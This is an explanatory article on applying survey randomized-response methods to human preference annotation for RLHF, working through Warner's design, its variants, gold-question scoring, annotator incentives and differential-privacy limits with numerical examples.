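# Can randomized response make AI annotators' preference judgments more honest?

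## Preference annotation and the randomized response method

Preference annotation is paid or volunteer work in which people say which of two or more AI outputs is better, or rate them. AI developers train chatbots on the results, which researchers call preference labels. Randomized response is a much older method from survey research. It adds chance to each person's reply, with known odds, so that researchers can estimate how many people in a group hold a view without learning which of them do. Researchers have used it to ask about drug use, tax evasion and cheating in exams, because people often deny such things when asked directly. Some comparisons between AI outputs are similarly awkward, and annotators may record the safe choice instead of the one they prefer. Whether randomized response would make preference labels more honest is an open question.

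### From a choice between two answers to a reward model

Developers collect preference labels mainly for reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025) describes three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A developer first trains a language model to follow users' requests. The developer then collects people's preferences between outputs and uses them to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which output people would prefer. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model so that its outputs earn higher scores from the reward model. Developers rely on comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can pick the better of two answers far more easily than they could write a good one. Some newer methods skip the reward model but still need the same labels.

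In a typical task, the annotator reads a prompt and two answers and marks a preference on a scale. A five-point scale runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", while an eight-point scale has no option for a tie. Developers often discard the strength of the preference and keep only which answer won. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, one of its early systems, and had them rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. Lambert reports that developers now buy much of this work from specialist vendors, on contracts that may run for six weeks with weekly deliveries. AI models also supply much of the feedback, although the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

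The reward model gives each answer a score, r. In the usual set-up, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. During training, the penalty for each label is −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer), which is small when the model scores the chosen answer well above the rejected one and large when it scores the chosen answer well below. The developer adjusts the model to minimize the average penalty.

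Hidden preferences can distort this calculation. Suppose a user asks whether the country should admit fewer immigrants. One answer bluntly says yes, citing wages and housing, while the other sets out considerations on each side and declines to choose. If 30% of annotators prefer the blunt answer and everyone records their real preference, the penalty is lowest when the cautious answer scores 0.85 higher, since that gap gives the blunt answer a 30% chance of winning. But if a third of the annotators who prefer the blunt answer choose the cautious one instead, the blunt answer's share of the labels falls to 20% and the best-fitting gap grows to 1.39. The developer then rewards caution more than annotators' preferences warrant, and could not detect the error from the labels.

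Comparisons that depend on people's values are not rare. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) collected 233,319 comparisons from annotators in five countries, using candidate answers that deliberately differ in the values they express. In their example, a user is struggling with a loss, and some people would prefer an answer that affirms religious faith while others would prefer a secular one. Few annotators would be ashamed of either choice. But the InstructGPT contractors worked on prompts that were occasionally controversial, and they also marked whether an output denigrated a protected class. A contractor who ranked a joke at some group's expense above a duller reply could leave a record of both preferring the joke and marking it as denigrating.

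### Fear of sanction and the wish to look good

Social desirability bias is the shift in answers that comes from wanting to look good, to other people or to oneself. Self-censorship means withholding or changing one's judgment for fear of disapproval or sanction. The two overlap, and both presuppose that the annotator has a view to hide. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) dispute that assumption for many annotations. Survey researchers have a working rule for spotting questions that invite such distortion. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, a 2025 study of survey respondents simulated by AI, coders reviewed items on immigration policy and other topics and marked as undesirable any answer that might make a person seem prejudiced, selfish or unsympathetic. The safe answer was usually neutral or moderate. By that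 rule, choosing a blunt answer about immigration is riskier for an annotator than choosing an even-handed one.

Lensvelt-Mulders, Hox and colleagues (2004), in *Meta-Analysis of Randomized Response Research*, distinguish two kinds of threat that a question can pose. An extrinsic threat is the risk of a sanction from someone else. An intrinsic threat is the discomfort of giving an answer that is very personal or damages the respondent's self-image.

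Annotators face a concrete extrinsic threat, because employers check their work and drop people who do badly. Many projects use gold questions, which are tasks with an answer fixed in advance. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes monitoring by experts as the industry's current main method of quality control. In *PLLuM* (2025), a project to build Polish language models, candidates rated and ranked 100 samples that experts had already labeled, and only those who agreed with the experts often enough went on to live work. Only annotators with extra training in ethical annotation received prompts on controversial topics. Annotators for *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a project on how AI agents should handle private information, had to explain every choice in writing. An AI model audited the explanations, people reviewed the annotators it flagged often, and the project removed those with confirmed low-quality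 work along with everything they had labeled.

None of these procedures singles out unpopular opinions, but a sincere dissenter and a careless worker can produce the same label. Even the trained InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) points out that genuine variation in preferences makes it hard to tell whether an annotator is trying. Annotators who want to keep the job therefore have a reason to guess the expected label when the topic is sensitive. This incentive does not establish that annotators actually do so.

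The intrinsic threat is to the annotator's self-image, and it can arise without a supervisor. An annotator may laugh at the joke and still rank it last because she does not like to think of herself as a person who finds it funny. Randomized response can hide a label's meaning from her employer, but she still knows her own preference, and at most the method spares her from stating it outright. It should therefore do more to reduce fear of sanction than to relieve a threat to self-image.

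Developers may not want the annotator's own view at all. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' judgments to new cases, and an annotator in this role is right to set aside a private opinion and apply company policy. They may provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have some authority to decide how the system should behave, as representatives of the wider population. Gold questions fit the first role well, since they measure conformity with the designers. Candor about private preferences matters most when annotators stand in for the public, either as evidence of its views or as its representatives, so those are the uses where randomized response could help. Developers do not always make clear which role they want annotators to play, and Lambert lists whether professional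 annotators follow their instructions or their own values as an open question in the field.

### Warner's spinner

The statistician Stanley Warner wrote in *Randomized Response* (1965) that people evade some questions in survey interviews out of modesty, "fear of being thought bigoted" or reluctance to confide in strangers. Interviewers usually responded by trying harder to win people's confidence. Warner doubted that persuasion could achieve much for some questions and proposed asking for less information instead.

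In Warner's design, chance decides whether the respondent replies to a statement or to its opposite. In the immigration example, the developer would give each annotator a spinner that points to "I prefer the blunt answer" with probability p, here 0.75, and to "I prefer the cautious answer" with probability 1 − p. The annotator reads both answers, decides which he prefers, and spins where nobody else can see. He then says "yes" if the statement under the pointer is true of him and "no" if it is false. The developer learns only whether he said "yes" or "no", not which statement came up.

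A "yes" can come about in two ways. Either the annotator prefers the blunt answer and the spinner pointed to it, or he prefers the cautious answer and the spinner pointed to that. If π is the true share of annotators who prefer the blunt answer, the expected share of "yes" replies is

observed share = π × p + (1 − π) × (1 − p)

The developer knows p and can count the replies, so the only unknown is π. Rearranging gives Warner's estimator:

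estimated share = (observed share + p − 1) / (2p − 1)

Suppose 400 of 1,000 annotators say "yes". The estimated share who prefer the blunt answer is (0.40 + 0.75 − 1) / (1.5 − 1), or 0.15 / 0.5, which is 30%. To check this, suppose 300 people prefer the blunt answer and 700 prefer the cautious one. The spinner would land on the statement matching their preference for about 225 of the first group and 175 of the second, giving 400 "yes" answers in total. Actual counts would vary around these figures, and the spinner adds variation of its own, so this method needs more annotators than direct questioning to reach the same precision.

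The same arithmetic protects each person. Of the 400 who said "yes", 175 prefer the cautious answer, so no employer can treat a "yes" as proof that someone prefers the blunt one. The protection is limited, because about 56% of the people who said "yes" prefer the blunt answer, against 12.5% of those who said "no", and a suspicious manager could treat the first group differently. Moving p towards one half narrows that difference. At one half, the replies carry no information and the formula would divide by zero. At p = 1, the spinner always points to the same statement and the procedure becomes ordinary direct questioning. Warner described p as setting how the burden of cooperation is shared, with less demanded of the respondent and more work left to the researcher as p approaches one half. Computer scientists now express such limits on disclosure with a number called epsilon.

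Warner also sketched a second version, which is closer to how annotation software works. The spinner points to "true" with probability p and to "false" otherwise, and the respondent makes a true or false statement accordingly. An annotator would click the answer he prefers three times out of four on average, and the other answer the rest of the time. The statistics are identical in both versions. Warner thought the psychology was probably quite different, which makes sense because the second version explicitly tells people to lie on some turns.

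Using either version for preference annotation raises difficulties that an opinion survey does not have. The spinner protects a person only if the developer cannot see where it landed, which is easier to believe of a die on one's own desk than of a button on the employer's website. Written explanations would remove the protection entirely, and 44% of the annotations that Zhang and colleagues collected include one. Gold questions also become much less useful, because a label that looks wrong may have come from the spinner. Warner's estimator recovers a share from many people's answers to the same question, but some items in the *PrivacyAlign* training data have as few as two annotations. Two randomized replies are too few to estimate a meaningful share, so a developer would have to correct for the noise across many different comparisons at once.

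### Forced, unrelated and crosswise questions

Warner expected other researchers to find better devices, and they soon produced many. *Randomized Response Techniques* (2023), a systematic review, traces nearly six decades of variants. But Blair, Imai and Zhou (2015), in *Design and Analysis of the Randomized Response Technique*, found surprisingly few applications for a method with so large a literature. Most of what follows concerns three designs, all of which would work for the immigration comparison.

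In the forced-response design, annotators answer a single question, such as "Do you prefer the blunt answer?", but chance sometimes determines the reply. *Sample Survey on Sensitive Topics* (De Schrijver, 2012) gives a common set of rules. The respondent rolls two dice in private, says "yes" on a total of 2, 3 or 4 and "no" on 11 or 12, regardless of the truth, and answers honestly on anything from 5 to 10. The reply is therefore a forced "yes" one time in six, a forced "no" one time in twelve, and honest three quarters of the time. If 30% of annotators prefer the blunt answer, about 39% will say "yes". To estimate the true share, the developer subtracts one sixth from the observed share and divides by three quarters. A person who prefers the cautious answer but rolls a 3 has to say "yes" to a view he does not hold, and De Schrijver notes that such people may be tempted to say "no" anyway.

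The unrelated-question design avoids forced replies, so nobody has to say anything false. Each respondent randomly gets either the sensitive question or a harmless one, such as whether he was born in August, and answers truthfully. The researcher picks a harmless question whose share of "yes" answers is already known, here about 8.5%. Using the same dice, a total from 5 to 10 would lead to the question about the blunt answer, and any other total to the question about August. The developer subtracts the expected number of "yes" replies to the August question from all "yes" replies and scales up the remainder. Because few "yes" replies come from the harmless question, with these numbers a "yes" points more strongly to the blunt answer than it does under Warner's spinner.

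The crosswise model, which Yu, Tian and Tang (2007) introduced in *Two new models for survey sampling with sensitive characteristic*, replaces the dice or spinner with a harmless question whose answer rate is known. The respondent reports only whether his answers to the sensitive question and the harmless one are the same or different. An annotator might ask himself whether he prefers the blunt answer and whether his mother was born in the first three months of the year. He ticks "same" if both answers are "yes" or both are "no", and "different" otherwise. The estimator has the same form as Warner's. With a birthday rate of 25%, and 30% of annotators preferring the blunt answer, about 60% would tick "same". Yu and colleagues saw three practical advantages: respondents never answer the sensitive question by itself, neither reply is obviously the embarrassing one, and the method works on paper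 forms as well as in interviews. The annotator's privacy depends on the employer not knowing when his mother was born.

### What the arithmetic leaves open

Each of these designs guarantees some deniability to a respondent who follows the rules, even if the respondent doesn't believe it. The estimate may still be inaccurate, because every formula above depends on respondents following the instructions given by the spinner or the dice, and a person who is still worried can ignore those instructions as easily as he could lie in answer to a direct question.

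Of the 1,000 annotators in the example, 300 prefer the blunt answer. If all 300 distrust the procedure and reply as though they preferred the cautious one, everybody says "yes" only when the spinner points to "cautious", which happens a quarter of the time. The developer counts about 250 "yes" replies, applies the formula, and gets (0.25 + 0.75 − 1) / 0.5, which is zero. If half of the 300 behave this way, the estimate is 15%. Direct questioning would produce the same figures if the same people lied, but with less noise.

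Warner thought it reasonable to expect people to cooperate more when they reveal less, but he called the matter "primarily an empirical question", and his tables comparing randomized response with direct questioning assume full honesty under randomization. Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues note that to answer an ordinary question, a person has to understand it, recall what is relevant, form a judgment and report it. With randomized response, the person must also understand and follow a second set of instructions, which creates new opportunities for error even among people who have nothing to hide.

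## What studies of annotation show about guarded judgments

Randomized response makes annotation more work, which is worthwhile only if annotators are holding back views that they would record with better protection. Researchers have found many preference labels that do not reflect a stable opinion, and they have described working conditions that give annotators reason to be guarded. But the studies below do not measure how often people hide a preference between two AI outputs because of how it might look.

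### Four causes of a misleading label

Suppose an annotator marks the cautious answer about immigration as better, although she does not prefer it. She may prefer the blunt answer but worry about what a supervisor would think, which is self-censorship. She may have no settled view and have picked one because the task required it. She may have clicked without reading. Or she may have followed guidelines that tell annotators to favor balance on political topics. The developer receives the same label in all four cases, but randomized response addresses only the first.

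| Cause | What the label reflects | What randomizing it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Self-censorship | The answer that seems safe to record | Might bring out the hidden view, if she trusts the method |
| No settled view | A choice that could differ tomorrow | Nothing useful, since she is not hiding a view |
| Carelessness | A click with little or no reading | Make the carelessness harder to detect |
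| Following the developer's rubric | The developer's standard | Add noise to the label the developer wanted |

People with no view can also distort the estimate. Suppose 200 of 1,000 annotators have no preference and pick at random, while 30% of the other 800 prefer the blunt answer. If asked directly, about 340 people will choose the blunt answer, 240 of them sincerely and 100 by chance. Warner's design would also give an estimate of about 34%, because a random choice is still random after a spinner has altered it, so it can't separate the 100 from the 240 either.

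### Inconsistent ratings in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for annotators without stable preferences by checking whether they gave similar scores to similar material. They used two public datasets: PRISM, in which people scored chatbot replies, and PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators scored how harmful prompts were. Software picked out pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored, and the researchers counted a gap of at least 15 points on a 100-point scale as inconsistent. By that test, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

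The PluriHarms figure overstates the problem because in four of its seven pairs of prompts, one prompt was more harmful than the other, so annotators had good reason to score them differently. On the three pairs with equivalent meanings, the differences were still large, with 29% of the paired ratings more than 15 points apart and 17% more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of the same request.

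In PRISM, the researchers examined 44 cases in which someone had scored the same reply to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as "non-attitudes", meaning that the person had no real opinion to report. One annotator had given the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified another 14 as preferences constructed on the spot, such as scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model. Four cases looked like confusion about the task, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion. These proportions apply only to ratings this inconsistent, not to preference labels in general.

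Inconsistent annotators also affected the overall verdicts. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Part of this difference may arise because a person who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They leave open whether such filtering would produce a better reward model.

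These findings are weak evidence of self-censorship. Ghafouri and colleagues' classification has no category for self-censorship, so they would have had to classify an annotator who became more guarded between two ratings as something else. They also describe the judgments in the PluriHarms analysis as anonymous and low-risk, so fear of sanction is unlikely to explain most of the swings there.

More importantly, a guarded annotator can be perfectly consistent. Someone who protects herself by marking every doubtful prompt as harmful would easily pass a consistency filter, while a candid colleague with mixed feelings might fail it. Filtering for consistency could therefore increase the share of guarded labels.

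### A proposed audit of annotators under strain

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) consider a different distortion. They suspect that prolonged strain, such as repeated exposure to distressing material, changes what annotators prefer. For example, a worn-down annotator might favor answers that offer immediate comfort. The paper proposes a method and a pilot study to test this hypothesis but reports no data from annotators.

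Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's planned pilot would compare how three successive versions of an open model answer 200 prompts, looking for the comforting style that the hypothesis predicts. It would not involve annotators either, and they acknowledge that finding this style would not establish that strained annotators had caused it. Testing their central prediction would require rating histories that companies keep private.

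An annotator whose preferences change under strain is not hiding anything, so randomized response would not help. But the paper's arithmetic also applies to self-censorship that pushes people toward cautious answers. If a fraction f of labels come from people under strain, and strain raises the chance of choosing a certain kind of answer by δ, that answer's overall share rises by f × δ. With f at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, the share rises by 3 points, say from 50% to 53%. Whether the cause is strain or self-censorship, hiring more annotators under the same conditions would measure the distorted share more precisely without correcting it.

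### Whose opinion the developer wants

In Coyne's terms, the annotators on InstructGPT extended the designers' judgments. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", and they tested how closely prospective annotators' rankings matched the researchers' own. If a contractor had randomized her labels, it would have been harder to tell whether she understood the standard.

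In a 2022 project that Coyne also describes, Anthropic's researchers instead mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and did not select them for agreement on those judgments. If the workers had censored themselves, the researchers would have lost information they wanted.

Many projects give less clear instructions. Coyne notes that OpenAI told its annotators to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying whose understanding of those words should count. Some annotators might then report their own views while others guess at company policy or public opinion. Self-censorship is then hard to identify even in principle. An annotator who privately enjoys a joke but labels it harmful may be hiding her opinion, or she may believe that nobody asked for it. A developer would need to specify whose views it wants before it could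 learn anything about candor from randomized response.

In their Community Alignment project, Zhang and colleagues told annotators to rely solely on their own opinions, adding, "Do not consider what you think the company or others might value." They also asked annotators to be honest and to leave out names, addresses and other identifying details. Everyone received the same instructions, so the data cannot show whether the appeal to honesty changed any labels.

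The project's attention tests were unlikely to discourage unpopular opinions. In one test, the prompt asked for an essay for a high school science project, and only one of the responses was an essay. The others were about a Mediterranean cruise, a recipe and a joke, so anyone who read the responses could pass, whatever their values. The project removed annotators who failed two or more of these tests during training.

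Other parts of the process gave a nervous annotator more reason for caution. During the main phase, annotators had to explain 28% of their choices in writing. Auditors graded samples of these explanations for quality, and the project removed people who repeatedly wrote poor ones. Overall, it removed more than 350 annotators who had failed multiple quality or performance checks. Although the auditors were not supposed to judge opinions, a person with an unpopular view still had to write it down and trust them to grade it fairly.

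Annotators could also avoid risky subjects. Zhang and colleagues kept politics and hate speech out of the prompts they prepared, but invited annotators to write their own about things that mattered to them, including religion and politics. An annotator worried about exposure could ask about a recipe instead. Randomized response cannot correct for this self-censorship, because it happens before there are two answers to compare.

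### Pay, rejection and surveillance

Research on annotation in general gives better grounds for suspecting self-censorship. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers on data annotation from 2020 to 2025. It uses the term "performative alignment" for workers in the Global South suppressing their own cultural understanding and guessing what the client wants, because they fear the client will otherwise refuse to pay. This is close to the behavior that randomized response is supposed to reduce, but the papers cover many kinds of annotation, and the review does not estimate how many labels such pressure changes.

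The underlying insecurity seems common. *Discipline and Label* (2024), drawing on earlier fieldwork, describes data annotation as often precarious and sometimes subject to tight surveillance and control. Munir and colleagues note that some proposed monitoring systems track workers' faces or brainwaves. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which describes an open dataset of preference labels, reports that Translated, one of the two vendors managing the annotators, lets them appeal bad reviews, ratings and disciplinary decisions. An appeals process should make dissent less dangerous, but it also confirms that workers on the platform can face such decisions.

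Munir and colleagues describe workers who are anxious about payment, which also suggests a limit to what a spinner can do. Hiding the meaning of a single label helps only if the client agrees not to reject work because of that label. A client who still rejects whatever looks wrong would sometimes punish annotators for following the spinner, and they would then have a strong reason to ignore it and give the expected answer.

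Fewer studies deal with annotators directly. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked 30 crowd workers to rate the fairness of short texts and explain which parts of their identity or background had influenced each judgment, then interviewed five of them. The workers gave thoughtful explanations, but the researchers also found a tension between this reflection and its emotional demands, including a sense of exposure. It is therefore plausible that people would hold back when a task ties their judgments to who they are. But all the workers did the same exercise, so the study cannot show whether disclosure changed the ratings.

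*Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) examines social desirability bias in AI models used as annotators. Their errors fell into three patterns: leniency, overcorrection and a pull toward neutral labels. People may behave differently, but if their bias also ran in several directions, a developer who compared only average labels could miss it, because one person's excessive harshness would offset another's excessive leniency.

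None of these studies isolates social desirability bias in people's preference labels. A convincing experiment would randomly assign annotators to work under their own names or anonymously, with the same tasks and pay, and compare their choices. It would need harmless comparisons as well as sensitive ones, since anonymity can also make people careless. If anonymous annotators chose the blunt immigration answer more often but judged recipes just as accurately, self-censorship would be the likely explanation. Without such an experiment, the case for randomized response in preference annotation rests on annotators' plausible incentives to hide their preferences.

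### How gold questions score an annotator

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* describes how a company might use gold questions to set pay. The company uses the answers to estimate how committed each annotator is, from 0 (labels at random) to 1 (takes care over every task). Everyone receives a base wage, and those whose estimate passes a threshold also receive a bonus.

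The paper recommends gold questions that have a clear answer and look like ordinary tasks. The researchers found such questions by selecting the comparisons for which an existing reward model's predictions were most certain. In an experiment with 90 annotators recruited through Prolific, they used some gold questions that resembled the rest of the work and others that contained an obvious instruction, such as "Please select the first option". The questions that resembled ordinary work better separated accurate annotators from inaccurate ones.

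Choosing gold questions with clear answers should keep most contested topics out of the test. But annotators cannot tell a good gold question from an ordinary one, so a person comparing two answers about immigration cannot rule out that the company has already decided which is correct. She may choose the answer that seems safer even if the company never penalizes anyone for a political opinion. Coyne advises against using gold questions at all when annotators are supposed to represent the public.

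*How Humans Help LLMs* gives a formula for this kind of scoring. It assumes that an annotator takes care over a share η of the tasks and flips a coin on the rest. The chance that her label matches an expert's is then

chance of a match = (1 + c × η) / 2

where c measures how closely the preferences of careful annotators agree with the expert's. If c is 0.8, a fully careful annotator matches the expert 90% of the time. Someone who flips a coin on one task in five has an η of 0.8 and matches 82% of the time.

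If annotators use the second version of Warner's design, clicking their preferred answer only with probability p, the formula becomes

chance of a match = (1 + (2p − 1) × c × η) / 2

At p = 0.75, the term 2p − 1 equals one half, so the spinner halves the amount by which each annotator's accuracy exceeds 50%.

| Annotator | Matches without the spinner | Matches with the spinner |
|---|---|---|
| Takes care over every task | 90% | 70% |
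| Flips a coin on one task in five | 82% | 66% |
| Flips a coin on every task | 50% | 50% |

A company that kept its old threshold for the bonus would therefore underpay careful people. It could lower the threshold, but it would still need many more gold questions to tell annotators apart. Suppose it wants at most a 5% chance of failing the fully careful annotator and at most a 5% chance of passing the one who is careless on a fifth of her tasks. By a standard approximation, it would need about 200 gold questions without the spinner and nearly 1,500 with it. *How Humans Help LLMs* uses 1,000 annotations as an example of a week's work, so the test with the spinner would take more than a week.

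Catching someone who clicks at random on every task is much easier. The number of gold questions needed rises from about 11 to about 62, within the few tens to a hundred that *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* recommends. A project using randomized labels could still remove people who do no real work, but it could not easily reward small differences in effort.

The same arithmetic limits the annotator's privacy, because the spinner hides the preference behind one label but not the pattern across several. With p at 0.75, someone who always prefers blunt answers will choose them about three quarters of the time, and someone who always prefers cautious answers will choose blunt ones about a quarter of the time. An employer who took the majority of nine such labels would identify either person's leaning correctly about 95% of the time. The median annotator in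 the Community Alignment project made 67 comparisons. Few of those would have concerned the same sensitive issue, but a project with many related questions would need more noise or a limit on how many each person answered.

One way around the conflict is to check annotators against themselves. *How Humans Help LLMs* proposes giving annotators some comparisons twice and measuring how often their two labels agree. A sincere dissenter can pass this test because nobody compares her choice with an expert's. But the test works poorly with randomized response. If annotators spin again for each repeat, a perfectly consistent one will repeat her label only 62.5% of the time at p = 0.75, while someone who clicks at random will do so 50% of the time.

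More simply, the company could randomize only the sensitive comparisons and use gold questions only on ordinary ones. It could then measure diligence directly, but it would not know whether annotators were equally careful with the sensitive tasks. It would also have to tell annotators that their answers to sensitive comparisons would never affect their pay or ratings. If they believed this, some might answer candidly without a spinner.

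## When noise makes honesty worthwhile: the theory

A promise never to use sensitive labels against anyone works only if annotators believe it. Randomization could give them another reason to be candid, because it limits what an employer can learn from a label even if the employer breaks the promise. In 1993 the economist Lars Ljungqvist worked out when that limit should be enough to make people tell the truth. QuantEcon's online lecture *Expected Utilities of Random Responses* explains his argument.

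### What an annotator saves by lying

Ljungqvist assumed that people feel uncomfortable when others think they belong to a sensitive group, and that they prefer truth to lies as long as the truth does not cost too much. In the simplest version, an annotator's satisfaction with a reply is

h × T − s × P(blunt | reply)

where T is 1 if the reply is true and 0 if it is false. P(blunt | reply) is the probability that an observer, having seen the reply, assigns to her preferring the blunt answer. The number h is the value she places on honesty, and s is how much she would mind if the observer were certain.

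Suppose the observer knows that 30% of annotators prefer the blunt answer and expects honest replies. Under direct questioning, choosing the blunt answer raises the observer's probability that the annotator prefers it from 30% to 100%, and choosing the cautious one lowers it to zero. An annotator who prefers the blunt answer therefore tells the truth only if h is at least s.

With Warner's spinner and p at 0.75, a "yes" raises the probability only to 56% and a "no" lowers it only to 12.5%, as in the earlier example of 1,000 annotators. A "yes" still nearly doubles the observer's estimate. But replacing a true "yes" with a false "no" now lowers that estimate by only 44 percentage points instead of 100, so honesty is the better choice for her whenever h is at least 0.44 × s.

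The spinner therefore changes the behavior only of people whose ratio of h to s is between 0.44 and 1. People with a higher ratio would be candid without it, and those with a lower ratio lie either way. Nobody knows how many annotators fall within this range. A noisier spinner, with p = 0.6, would lower the required ratio to 0.17, so more people would answer honestly. As QuantEcon points out, enough noise makes honesty worthwhile for anyone who values it at all, although the estimate becomes less precise.

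The other designs protect people to different degrees. With the same 30% share, the dice rules for the forced-response and unrelated-question designs, and a birthday rate of 25% for the crosswise model, the figures are:

| Design | Observer's probability after the riskier reply | After the safer reply | Ratio of h to s needed for honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questioning | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |
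| Unrelated-question | 94% | 9% | 0.85 |
| Forced-response | 70% | 4% | 0.66 |
| Warner's design and crosswise model | 56% | 12.5% | 0.44 |

The temptation to lie depends on the gap between the two probabilities, so a false "no" is most tempting when a "no" clears the respondent completely. QuantEcon uses this point to answer the objection that a clever respondent will always say "no". The researcher can remove the temptation by designing the survey so that a "no" also leaves some suspicion. *Designing randomized response surveys to support honest answers to stigmatizing questions* (2023) works out the full set of designs that make honesty worthwhile in a model of this kind, and which of them an interviewer who also wants accuracy would choose.

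### Annotators with nothing to hide

Randomization spreads suspicion across annotators without reducing the total. If everyone follows Warner's spinner, the observer's estimated probability that an annotator prefers the blunt answer averages 45% for those who do and 23% for those who prefer the cautious one. Honest answers to a direct question would have given 100% and 0%. The average across all annotators is 30% either way.

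Under direct questioning, people who prefer the cautious answer have no reason to lie, since the truth is also the safe reply. With the spinner, 175 of them in the example have to say "yes", and doing so honestly raises suspicion of them by 44 points, just as it does for anyone else who has to say "yes". An annotator with a ratio of 0.3 who prefers the cautious answer would be honest without the spinner and dishonest with it. John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2018), in *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth*, found in experiments that people do worry about being misread in this way.

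The calculation also assumes that following the device feels honest. That is reasonable for Warner's original design, where every "yes" or "no" is a true reply to the statement under the pointer. It is less obvious when the software tells an annotator to click the answer she likes less, or when a dice roll requires her to say "yes" to a view she does not hold. If she cares whether the recorded label is true, she may get no satisfaction from obeying, and a person who prefers the cautious answer would then have two reasons to refuse an instruction to click the blunt one.

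### Epsilon and what it limits

Computer scientists call this kind of protection local differential privacy: each person randomizes her data before anyone else sees them, with a stated limit on what they reveal. Han and Hashimoto (2026), in *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks*, use the idea to estimate how much text in a collection came from AI without identifying individual users. In their definition, a method has a limit of epsilon (ε) if, for every possible reply and any two possible truths,

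P(reply | one truth) ≤ e^ε × P(reply | the other truth)

The smallest epsilon that satisfies this is the natural logarithm of the largest ratio between the two probabilities. With Warner's spinner at p = 0.75, someone says "yes" with probability 0.75 if they prefer the blunt answer and 0.25 if they prefer the cautious one. The ratio is 3 for both "yes" and "no", so epsilon is ln 3, or about 1.1. The same calculation gives about 2.3 for the forced-response dice and 3.6 for the unrelated-question design.

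Epsilon limits how far a reply can move an observer's odds and, unlike the probabilities in the table, doesn't depend on what the observer believed beforehand. If an observer starts at 30%, or odds of 3 to 7, a "yes" multiplies the odds by 3, giving 9 to 7, or 56%. The same reply would move a manager who already suspected the annotator from 70% to 87.5%.

The blog post *Randomized response, differential privacy, and the elusive biased coin* gives a more intuitive reading, in terms of the probability q that a person reports the opposite of the truth:

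ε = ln((1 − q) / q)

An epsilon of 1 means reporting the opposite about 27% of the time, and an epsilon of 0.1 means 47.5%, nearly a coin toss. The post calls the guarantee pessimistic because it must hold even if everyone else's data are exposed.

Epsilon adds up when an annotator answers several questions that depend on the same preference. For three replies it is three times ln 3, or about 3.3, and three "yes" replies would raise the observer's estimate from 30% to 92%. To keep the total at 1.1, a developer would have to make each reply much noisier.

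However, limiting what an observer can infer does not necessarily limit the harm to the annotator. The formula for satisfaction treats harm as proportional to the observer's probability, but a manager might drop every annotator who more likely than not prefers the blunt answer. An annotator at 56% would then suffer as much as one at 100%, and the spinner would protect her only if p were below 0.7, which would keep the manager's probability after a "yes" below 50%. Epsilon also does not depend on s, so two annotators with the same spinner get the same guarantee even if suspicion would hardly bother one and the other would lose her income.

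Noise also can't help when an annotator hides her view from herself. Suppose she laughs at an offensive joke but sincerely believes that she prefers the duller reply. She will follow the spinner's instructions according to that belief. Because she doesn't think she is lying, changing her incentive to lie has no effect, and the developer's estimate will wrongly count her as preferring the duller reply.

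### Several stable outcomes

An observer's suspicion also depends on what other people do. If many annotators say "no" when they should say "yes", a "no" becomes less reassuring. In *Eliciting Private Information with Noise* (2013), Blume, Lai and Lim accounted for this by analyzing randomized response as a game. They looked for equilibria, in which nobody gains by replying differently and the observer draws the right conclusions from how people behave.

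Their game has one interviewer and one respondent, who is equally likely to have the stigmatized trait or not. Under direct questioning, if honesty is worth no more than half as much as avoiding stigma, everyone gives the same reply and the interviewer learns nothing. If honesty is worth more than half as much as avoiding stigma, but still less than avoiding it, people with the trait admit it some of the time. Chen, Sheffet and Vadhan (2014), in *Privacy Games*, similarly found that people who value privacy may randomize their own choices, sometimes in the manner of randomized response. A researcher cannot easily correct for this private randomizing because she doesn't know the odds.

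With randomized questions, a noisy enough device makes it an equilibrium for everyone to tell the truth. At a ratio of one quarter, the sensitive question has to come up between 37.5% and 62.5% of the time, but not exactly half. Other equilibria can exist under the same rules, and the researcher can only set the odds, not choose among them. In some of these equilibria people are truthful only part of the time, and when the ratio is one half or less there are also equilibria in which replies carry no information.

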